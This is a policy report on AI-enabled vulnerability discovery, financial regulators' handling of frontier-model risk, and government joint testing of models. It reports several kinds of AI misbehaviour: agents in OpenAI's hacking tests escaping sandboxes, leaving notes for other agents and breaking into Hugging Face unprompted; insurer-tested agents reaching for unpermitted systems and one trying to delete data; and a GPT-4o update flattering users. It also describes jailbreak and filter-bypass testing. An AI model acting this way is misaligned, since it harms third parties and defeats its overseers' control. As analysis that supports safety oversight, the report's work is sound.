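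VulnCheck's other main argument is that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence against the project, which aimed to repair flaws before attackers used them. The number would be low if the flaws were unimportant, but also if they were repaired in time. As KIberblick points out, VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. Anthropic sells the models that find them, so neither company is a neutral judge.

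### The people who have to write the repair

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program for transferring data. In May, Mythos reported five "confirmed" flaws in it, but after hours of checking only one remained, and it was of low severity. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic by November. VulnCheck counted 34, of which 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still needed an assessment.

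This is only one project, but it fits a wider pattern in the severity ratings. Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating to 88% of the findings they both assessed. But among the findings in the September ledger that both Claude and maintainers assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic attributes this difference to each project having its own rules for severity. A maintainer may also know that the faulty code almost never runs, which is hard to see from outside.

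The outside check in step two should spare maintainers some of this work, but most reports skip it. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 of its 5,087 reports, or 63%, without the firms' check. In many cases the maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" and offers maintainers free scans whose results they can sort through themselves. Maintainers get the information sooner, but they also take on the validation work that Anthropic could not keep up with.

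Too many reports can damage the disclosure process. Since 26 October, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Attackers can therefore read those reports as soon as curl's maintainers can.

AI can also write patches, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos for this. Customers of another Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times the number that open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic attributes the difference to those customers repairing their own code, which meant they did not have to wait for a volunteer. A company can pay its engineers to drop other work, test a patch and release it the same day.

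Patches written by AI models still need checking. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two models repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom succeeded completely. They often blocked one route to a flaw and left another open, or changed how the program behaved. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.8, now has a stronger successor, so newer systems may do better. Maintainers will still want to understand a change before shipping it to millions of machines.

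Most of the money Anthropic announced in April was not directed at this bottleneck. The company offered up to $100 million in credits for running the model and $4 million in donations. The credits can help people find flaws and write patches, but they do not pay for maintainers' time. A government that wants safer software should probably first pay maintainers, or engineers they trust, to review and fix flaws.

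It could also ask companies that search for flaws at scale to do more of the work themselves. KIberblick runs a small AI search and checks every finding before reporting it. It found 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have repaired 80% of them. These are its own figures for a much smaller programme, and some of the difference may come from easier flaws or more responsive projects. But they suggest that a few well-tested reports can achieve more than many doubtful ones. An agency that follows Glasswing should therefore ask how many flaws maintainers have repaired and how long each repair took, because the number of candidates mostly shows how much scanning Anthropic has done.

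### The August letter

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several banks and security firms, published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* counted nearly 130 signatories. The letter warns that attacks using AI will become far more common within months and that defenders have limited time to prepare.

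The letter asks governments to pay for cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) reports that it also asks governments to coordinate across borders and impose consequences on attackers. It asks AI developers to give more defenders funding, training and access to capable models. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence* (Constantin, 2026) points out that European law already requires the reporting that the companies request.

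Many of the signatories sell security products or AI models and would gain from the spending they recommend, but the need is real. The dashboard counts a flaw as repaired when the maintainer releases a patch, but a hospital remains exposed until someone installs it. Public money would help hospitals and water companies install patches, provided enough of it goes to staff and not just subscriptions. It would do little for the volunteers who have to write the patches.

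It is harder to decide how widely to share the models. Each new user might misuse a model or have their login stolen, but a defender without access may face an attacker who has a similar model from elsewhere. Giving customers only the results of a scan, as Anthropic began to do in August, reduces the risk of misuse but does not remove it, because an attacker could use a list of flaws in a widely used program. Anthropic therefore has to check both who the customer is and whose code they want to scan.

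Anthropic still makes these decisions about its own models. In April it suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be better suited to run work on this scale. Such a body could apply the same test to a small water company as to a large bank, and identify important programs that nobody had yet offered to repair.

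## Briefing financial regulators on cyber risk and service failures

Banks run much of the software that Anthropic's models searched for flaws under Project Glasswing, and many now use AI models in their own work. Financial regulators therefore want to know from frontier developers how much the newest models help attackers, and what happens to banks when a model fails. In 2026 the first question was raised at the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international watchdog that the G20 group of large economies created after the 2008 financial crisis.

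### A board that can only recommend

The FSB's members are the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions and groups of regulators and central bank experts (FSB, 2026). The United States, China and Russia all belong. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs it. Members agree on recommendations, and each country decides whether to put them into law. The FSB can publish reviews of countries' progress, but it cannot write binding rules, inspect a bank or make an AI company answer questions.

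After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about it. Bailey said at Columbia University that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". FSB representatives discussed the model during the International Monetary Fund's April meetings. Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* describes how the FSB began collecting what its members knew to share it among them. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, who heads the FSB's main committee on risks, said there was no immediate crisis. Most members probably had little to contribute, because hardly any financial authority had used the model.

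Bailey then asked Anthropic itself. On 18 May, Palyekar and Parashuraman reported for Reuters that, according to the Financial Times, Anthropic would brief leading finance ministries and central banks from the FSB on weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's defences. The Financial Times cited unnamed people familiar with the plan. An FSB spokesperson said only that it "welcomes engagement with Anthropic and other firms" on such risks.

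There appears to be no public confirmation that the briefing took place. FSB members met in London two weeks after the report. Their published summary names powerful AI models as one of two new developments that had complicated the risks, but does not mention Anthropic. Bailey's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026), written to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July, says the Bank of England was dealing directly with leading AI companies, but does not mention a briefing to the FSB. Five days later, in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Bailey said he had talked to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about Mythos.

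Anthropic and the FSB's chair did talk, and a private briefing for members may well have happened too. But outsiders do not know who attended, what they heard or whether they acted differently afterwards. Bailey's July letter used the May count of candidates from Anthropic's public dashboard as its figure for the flaws Mythos had found. Bailey may have known much more in confidence, but could not use it to inform Parliament.

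Some secrecy is reasonable, but the FSB could at least publish the date of such a meeting, the organisations present and the subjects discussed. The Bank of England does something similar for its AI Consortium, a standing forum with private companies. It published the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June in early August.

### What a developer knows that a bank does not

In the July letter, Bailey wrote that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how quickly and thoroughly firms fix their flaws, how the technology improves, and how soon attackers get the best models. Banks can tell regulators about their own repairs but know much less about the other two factors.

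A developer knows what its unreleased models can do, roughly when it plans to release them and how often people bypass its safeguards. Bailey wrote that the best models were expensive to use at scale and still struggled to operate covertly against well-defended targets. A developer such as Anthropic could measure both. If, for example, the cost of finding and exploiting a typical flaw fell from $20,000 to $2,000 in six months, regulators would have to plan for many more attackers, even if the most skilled ones had gained nothing.

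A forum with Chinese and Russian members is a poor place to describe an individual unrepaired flaw in payment software, particularly for a company that has publicly accused the Chinese state of sponsoring attacks that used the company's model. Regulators mostly need to know how many serious flaws remain in the software that banks share and when fixes will be available.

Repairs also carry risk. Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, told the committee that upgrades can disrupt a bank's systems without any attack. If Anthropic were about to report several hundred flaws in a database that most banks use, giving supervisors a few weeks' notice would let them ask banks to have testing staff ready and postpone other changes. No single bank could give that warning, because each sees only its own part of the work.

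### Regulators without the model

At the time of the reported briefing, the White House had asked Anthropic not to extend access to Mythos Preview beyond its first partners yet (The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*). Many banks outside the United States had no access. Euro-area finance ministers demanded it, and Japan's largest banks obtained it around mid-May. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*, bank supervisors elsewhere were pressing for either direct access to the model or an arrangement through a regulator.

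Access also differed among American institutions. The Federal Reserve went without the model for at least three months after warning the banks about it, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). The Fed runs payment systems that attackers might target. It also supervises banks, and a supervisor who has never used the model has to take a bank's word for what the model can find.

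A country without access to the new AI models still benefits when the maintainer of a widely used program releases a patch, because its banks can install the patch too. But it doesn't get this benefit for software written for its own banks or payment network unless someone with access scans it. The IMF warned that emerging and developing countries may be disproportionately exposed because they have fewer resources, according to the Financial Times' *IMF warns new AI models risk ‘systemic’ shock to finance*.

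Bailey accepted that some restriction on access was an important part of managing the danger. But central banks could receive scan results for their critical systems without running the model, much as Anthropic's business customers have been able to since August. The FSB could help decide which systems to scan first, because its members know which payment networks and clearing houses matter to several countries, something Anthropic cannot easily judge from its customer list.

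### What the board published

Most of the FSB's published work on AI in 2026 dealt with how banks should use it. On 10 June the FSB opened a consultation on 12 "sound practices", with comments due by 22 July. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the practices were not designed for the risks of frontier AI, although Bailey told Parliament that the cybersecurity practice included some early lessons from it. The FSB's list of public responses (2026) includes bankers' associations, insurers and small AI firms, but not Anthropic. That was a missed opportunity, because one of the practices concerns dependence on outside AI suppliers, and a developer could have explained how much notice it can give before changing or retiring a model.

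In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 31 August, Bailey wrote that the most immediate concern about frontier AI was that it could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), firms should be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines, without trusting anything the intruder might have touched. Bailey also asked governments to support the safe release of models. Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey thought many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

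That last request shows the FSB's weakness most clearly. Finance ministries can tell a bank to improve its backups, but few have any authority over when an AI company releases a model. The European Central Bank could act on the part that concerned banks, and it told euro-area banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with AI-related threats (PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*).

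The final sound practices appeared on 15 October. They are voluntary, and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists all 12. One case in the FSB's report comes from a large life insurer, whose tests showed that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. These findings came from a customer, and they are at least as useful to other insurers as anything the developer could have told them, because they show how agents behave when connected to an insurer's systems. Basar reports in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026) that safe adoption will remain on the FSB's agenda in 2027.

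### Failures without an attacker

Resilience, the ability to keep working through a disruption and recover afterwards, is harder to achieve when many firms depend on the same supplier. The FSB speech *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* gives the example of a Google Cloud failure in London on 20 October. The failure disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at Revolut, a financial app, and affected several other institutions.

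An AI model can keep answering while its answers get worse, whereas a cloud failure is usually obvious because a payment either goes through or doesn't. Two developers have published detailed accounts of models getting worse in this way.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, led the model to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it towards those with higher scores. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often favour answers that agree with them, and the new score weakened the effect of an existing score that had limited flattery.

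OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and began releasing the update on 24 April 2025. By 27 April the company had enough evidence of a problem to change the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release even when test results look good, to add tests for sycophancy and to let some users try updates early.

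Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model, but a routine change on 29 August made it more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. The second fault made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a hidden bug in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, which sometimes made Claude miss the most likely next word.

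| Fault | Started | Repair | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: flattering update | 24 April 2025 | Old version restored by about 29 April | About 5 days |
| Anthropic: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Fixed on 4 September; fix in place across Anthropic's own service by 16 September | 30 to 42 days |
| Anthropic: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | Change reversed on 2 September | 8 days |
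| Anthropic: wrong choice of words | 25 August 2025 | Changes reversed on 4 and 12 September, depending on the model | 10 to 18 days |

Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its overall scores barely changed. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different machines. Privacy rules limit when engineers may read customers' conversations, which made it harder to find examples. Anthropic then introduced more sensitive tests, began running them continuously on the live service and started building better tools for investigating complaints.

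In both cases users noticed a problem before the company understood it. A bank should therefore keep its own test questions with known answers and run them daily on whatever model it uses. If a bank had asked Claude the same 500 questions about its lending rules each morning in August 2025, it might have noticed the worst of the faults. It would probably have missed the first fault in its early weeks, because at most about four of the 500 answers would have come from the wrong servers, and most of those might still have been correct.

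These accounts are unusually frank, and an engineer at another company could learn from them, but they are less useful to a bank supervisor. OpenAI did not say how many people were affected, and neither company described the effects on particular industries. Both also chose when to publish, and customers cannot know about faults that a developer investigated but did not disclose.

In June 2026, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were withdrawn for 18 days after a US export-control directive, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). This is probably the best documented loss of an AI service that year, and it had no technical cause. A bank that was using one of the models to check its software had to stop, switch to another model or wait, and a backup data centre would not have helped. *When machines attack*, a paper published by the Bank for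 International Settlements, calls this "sovereign access" risk, in which one provider's policy decision can disrupt firms in many countries. A bank outside the United States therefore has good reason to keep a second model, preferably from another country, ready for any task it cannot suspend for three weeks.

### What the law asks of suppliers

Two sets of rules now cover technology companies that banks depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. The UK's regime for critical third parties came into force the same month, but its rules bind a supplier only after the Treasury designates it (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, 2026).

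| | EU: DORA | UK: critical third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | The three European supervisory authorities for finance | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice |
| First designations | 19 companies, November 2025 | 4 companies, from 13 July 2026 |
| Who reports an incident | The bank | The designated supplier, to regulators and affected firms |
| Deadlines for reports | First notice within 4 hours of classing the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it; update within 72 hours; final report within a month of the update | First report as soon as practicable; updates when circumstances change; final report within a reasonable time |
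| Other deadlines for suppliers | 60 days to say whether they will follow a recommendation | Interim self-assessment within three months of designation, then one every year |
| Main sanctions | Daily fines of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months, for refusing information or inspections | Public censure, or limits on serving financial firms |

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt notices at 10 a.m. on a Monday that an AI system is wrongly clearing suspicious payments. At 3 p.m. it classifies the incident as major. It must notify its regulator by 7 p.m., send an update by 7 p.m. on Thursday and deliver a final report within a month after that. To meet those deadlines, it needs the developer to tell it quickly what went wrong. DORA therefore requires the bank's contract to include the supplier's help with incidents, free or at a price agreed beforehand. If the system supports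 an important function, the contract must also oblige the supplier to report problems that could seriously affect the service.

The voluntary accounts were not much slower than this. OpenAI published its full explanation eight days after the release began. Anthropic published its account 43 days after the first fault began, but only a day after the repair had reached all of its own service. The greater difference is at the start, because these regimes did not require either company to warn banks while it was still investigating. But even DORA's deadlines would have done little in the first weeks of Anthropic's routing fault, because they start only when a bank notices a problem. Supervisors worried about AI should examine how banks detect bad answers at least as closely as how fast they report them.

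Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the EU's first list of critical technology providers to the financial sector or among the UK's four designated critical third parties. Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) reports that the UK designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Oracle's British arm. The three cloud businesses are also on the EU list, alongside companies such as Bloomberg and IBM (National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*). Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, so some AI developers are under this supervision through a subsidiary, but regulators chose them for their importance as cloud and software suppliers.

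Many banks reach Claude or the models behind ChatGPT through one of those clouds. Supervisors can ask Amazon whether its service was running properly, but the developer may have the answer. Anthropic's routing fault also affected up to 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform.

Leaving the developers out may still be right for now. FCA's *Critical third parties* describes the British test as whether disruption at the supplier could threaten financial stability or confidence in the system. A bank that uses a model to summarise documents can manage without it for a day. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that trading by AI agents was still "more talk than actuality". Regulators will need to notice when that changes. They can learn little from a register of contracts, because the same contract can cover a few summaries or every fraud check the bank makes. Each year, a developer could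 give them, in confidence, the number of financial firms using each model, the volume of requests, and the share that could move to another model within a day. Banks would have to supply the last figure, since the developer cannot see their backup plans.

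## Joint testing by companies and government institutes

Two government institutes can use AI models that most financial authorities could only ask about in 2026, often before the models are released. The US centre, part of the standards agency NIST, opened as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026, when it issued guidance on AI incidents, its name had changed again, to CAISSI. Britain set up its counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), after the first AI safety summit in 2023. Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements with developers.

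Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first US joint testing agreements in August 2024, which NIST called "just the start". On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The xAI agreement matters because the company is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum and does not receive the Forum's private warnings. Amazon and Meta are members, but neither announcement named them.

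### What a company hands over

Developers protect a model in layers. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters over the requests and answers, and ban users who keep trying. Suppose a tester sends 100 dangerous requests to a fully protected model and gets no useful answer. The model may be unable to give one, its training may have made it refuse, or the filters may have blocked the requests or answers. The tester cannot tell which, so they cannot predict what would happen if one layer failed.

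Companies therefore often give the institutes versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that from May 2025 UK AISI received unreleased prototypes of safeguards, models without certain guardrails, the company's internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts so that the testers could keep working. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists similar help, including documents on how the company's safeguards fit together, information on known weaknesses, and the scores its filters gave as the testers worked.

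Both companies also supplied their engineers' time. OpenAI's teams met UK AISI about once a week, and Anthropic kept in daily contact with the testers during critical periods. An engineer could change a safeguard and ask the testers to attack it again.

A thief would gain more from an unprotected model and a guide to its safeguards than from almost any single jailbreak. The 2026 US agreements allow testing in classified environments, which should help protect both the models and the secret questions government experts may want to ask them.

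### The accounts of September 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of this work on 12 September 2025.

| | OpenAI with CAISI | OpenAI with UK AISI | Anthropic with both institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they tested | ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer | Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Filters that detect jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
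| When | July 2025 | From May 2025 until at least August | Over about a year |
| Weaknesses found | 2 | More than a dozen reports | Five examples, no total |
| Time to repair | One business day | Not published | Not published |

In some circumstances, the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws quickly, but CAISI had attacked the released product, so customers had probably been using it with the flaws for days or weeks.

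UK AISI looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a safeguard for a wide range of harmful requests. Its reports led OpenAI to change the product, enforce its rules better and train its filters further. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Its testers could still find universal attacks, but developing one triggered so many alerts that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. That is reassuring about a lone attacker with one account, but less so about a group with thousands of fraudulent accounts, like the one that copied Claude's abilities for Alibaba.

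Anthropic's five examples were all ways of getting harmful material past its filters. The company patched one weakness and improved its detection in response to two more. For a fourth, it redesigned the safeguard to resist the whole class of attack. The testers found the fifth with a system they had built to improve attacks automatically, and Anthropic was still using the result to strengthen its defences when it published.

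These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because the products differed and testers are likely to find more weaknesses when a company gives them more access. A short list of weaknesses may reflect either a strong safeguard or limited access. OpenAI points out that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without the inside information it had provided.

### A nuclear filter tested on invented conversations

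The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. It knows which questions would matter to someone building a bomb, but much of that knowledge is secret. Anthropic can read what people ask Claude, but it has to protect their privacy and lacks the NNSA's expertise. Hersman's proposed fusion centre is meant to close gaps like this one, a small part of which the two organisations had closed by August 2025.

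Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began working together in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment to see what information they could extract. The agency then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations, and did not need to know the secrets behind each indicator to do so.

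The organisations also had to test the classifier without showing the NNSA any users' conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the agency and generated hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked whether each label was right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

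Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and gave the right label to 96.2% of the total. These figures also reveal roughly how many prompts of each kind were in the test. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so 5.2% of the harmful prompts must equal 3.8% of all prompts:

3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73

Nearly three quarters of the prompts were therefore harmful. If there were 300 in all, about 220 were harmful, and the classifier missed about 11 of them. Only about 80 were harmless. The classifier raised no false alarms on these, which is encouraging, but by the usual statistical standard that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%. At that rate, 10,000 real conversations about nuclear subjects, which are overwhelmingly harmless, would produce nearly 400 false alarms.

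The test was also limited because the NNSA supplied the indicators, the examples and the final check. It mainly showed that the classifier applied the agency's list correctly, and more prompts would not have shown whether the list covered everything someone in a weapons programme might ask.

Anthropic then ran the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It produced false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who were deliberately asking worrying questions and did not know it was running.

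That last result came from a fair blind test, but Anthropic's account includes no example of a real user seeking a weapon and no error rates for real traffic. The NNSA cannot supply those rates either, because by design it does not see users' conversations. Anthropic could estimate the false alarms by reviewing a sample of flagged conversations. Misses are much harder to count, because staff would have to read a very large number of unflagged conversations to find even one.

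Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool.

### What testing adds, and what it costs

A company's report contains only what the company has understood and chosen to include. Government testers can ask their own questions and investigate odd results. CAISI at first thought the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers because OpenAI's other protections blocked their use. A report written at that point would have described two minor bugs. But CAISI's team, which included experts in both ordinary software security and AI agents, kept working until it had combined the flaws into an attack.

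Joint testing also keeps dangerous details within a small group. An institute can tell ministers that a model has become much better at hacking without passing on the model's design or the prompts that revealed the skill. The company can fix a weakness before anyone outside the group learns of it. A written report that left out these details would often be too vague to act on.

The public sees very little of this joint testing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That month, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking skills, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The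 framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Even the successes of 2025 became public mainly through the companies, which have little reason to describe weaknesses they have decided not to fix. NIST confirmed that CAISI's work had led to concrete security improvements, but both NIST and the UK AI Security Institute referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the details.

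Access also depends on consent, and the company's consent might not be enough. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. It wanted to secure American systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), citing Politico. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

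The Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work. The interruption was short, but a few weeks can be all the time between finishing a model and releasing it. UK AISI can still test a model after release, but by then customers and attackers can already use it.

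An institute that needs access to a company's next model may hesitate to criticise the last one. I know of no proven case, and evidence would be hard to find, because a softened report would look much like an honest report on a model that tested well.

The US centre has another reason for caution. In November ABC News, citing two former government officials, reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money, which it needs because its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. The centre fired one director within days of hiring them in April, lost the next after a few months, and has had no permanent head since.

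OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI to lead the testing of the most advanced systems. This is partly self-interested, since the company also wants a single national regime, which would be simpler for it than a different law in every state. Even so, a larger budget would help CAISI keep good staff.

A legal right to test models before release would make an institute less dependent on companies' goodwill. But the work in 2025 relied on much more than access to the models. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI in response to its findings, and a company legally required to cooperate might provide only what the law listed. A law could guarantee basic access and leave closer cooperation voluntary, so that an institute could publish an unwelcome result without losing its ability to test models.

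### Testing during a political fight

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether this kind of cooperation could survive serious conflict. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. In February 2026, President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to PBS. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", which required military contractors to remove its software from their work for the Pentagon.

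In early March, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) pointed out that the order put the nuclear project in doubt. The NNSA is not part of the Pentagon, but the president's order reached well beyond it. A judge in California then granted Anthropic's request for a pause, while a court in Washington refused one. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company therefore could not take part in new Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies while the cases continued.

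By then several agencies wanted to use Claude Mythos Preview, which gave the government a strong reason to keep talking. "There's progress with the White House," an official said in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), adding that there was none with the Pentagon. On 5 May, NIST announced that CAISI had renegotiated its existing testing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that, two weeks later, government lawyers defended the designation in court while other officials worked out how to adopt Mythos.

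According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the California court ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, and an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September.

Technical cooperation with CAISI therefore seems to have survived, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The government badly wanted Anthropic's model, and a judge limited the damage within weeks. A smaller developer with an ordinary model might have had neither advantage. The designation also concerned whether the military could rely on Claude, and a government that distrusts a company has, if anything, more reason to test its models.

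There appears to be no public account of whether the work with the NNSA continued after February. The classifier runs on Anthropic's systems, so the company could keep using it without the agency. But Anthropic could not replace the agency's secret knowledge. If the NNSA learned that people in weapons programmes had started asking different questions, it would need a way to tell the company.

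## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach and its investigation

Developers also test dangerous abilities without a government institute. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents escaped through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. Without being told to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, they then used leaked access keys and further flaws to break into it.

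In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI attributed most of the attack to a research model it never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using with stronger safeguards. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for several of its systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

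### From the first signs to publication

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's report. The break-in is dated to 11 July because agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers that day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | – |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet; around this time an OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access | 14 days |
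| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a hacking test, which they allowed to continue | 32 days |
| 5 July | Staff opened a security incident after the agents' traffic crashed the shared service | 8 days |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed on a rebuilt service | 2 days |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | 1 day |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | 3 days |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off their access | 2 days |
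| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | 3 days |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI started the investigation that uncovered its agents' role | 3 days |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face | 1 day |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | 1 day |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports | 36 days |

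The signs in late May came about six weeks before the July break-in. On 26 May, agents also used other people's leaked keys to create a repository and a small application on Hugging Face itself. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the break-in, and its report does not make clear whether anyone noticed it at the time. A warning in May would have let Hugging Face cancel those keys and look for others.

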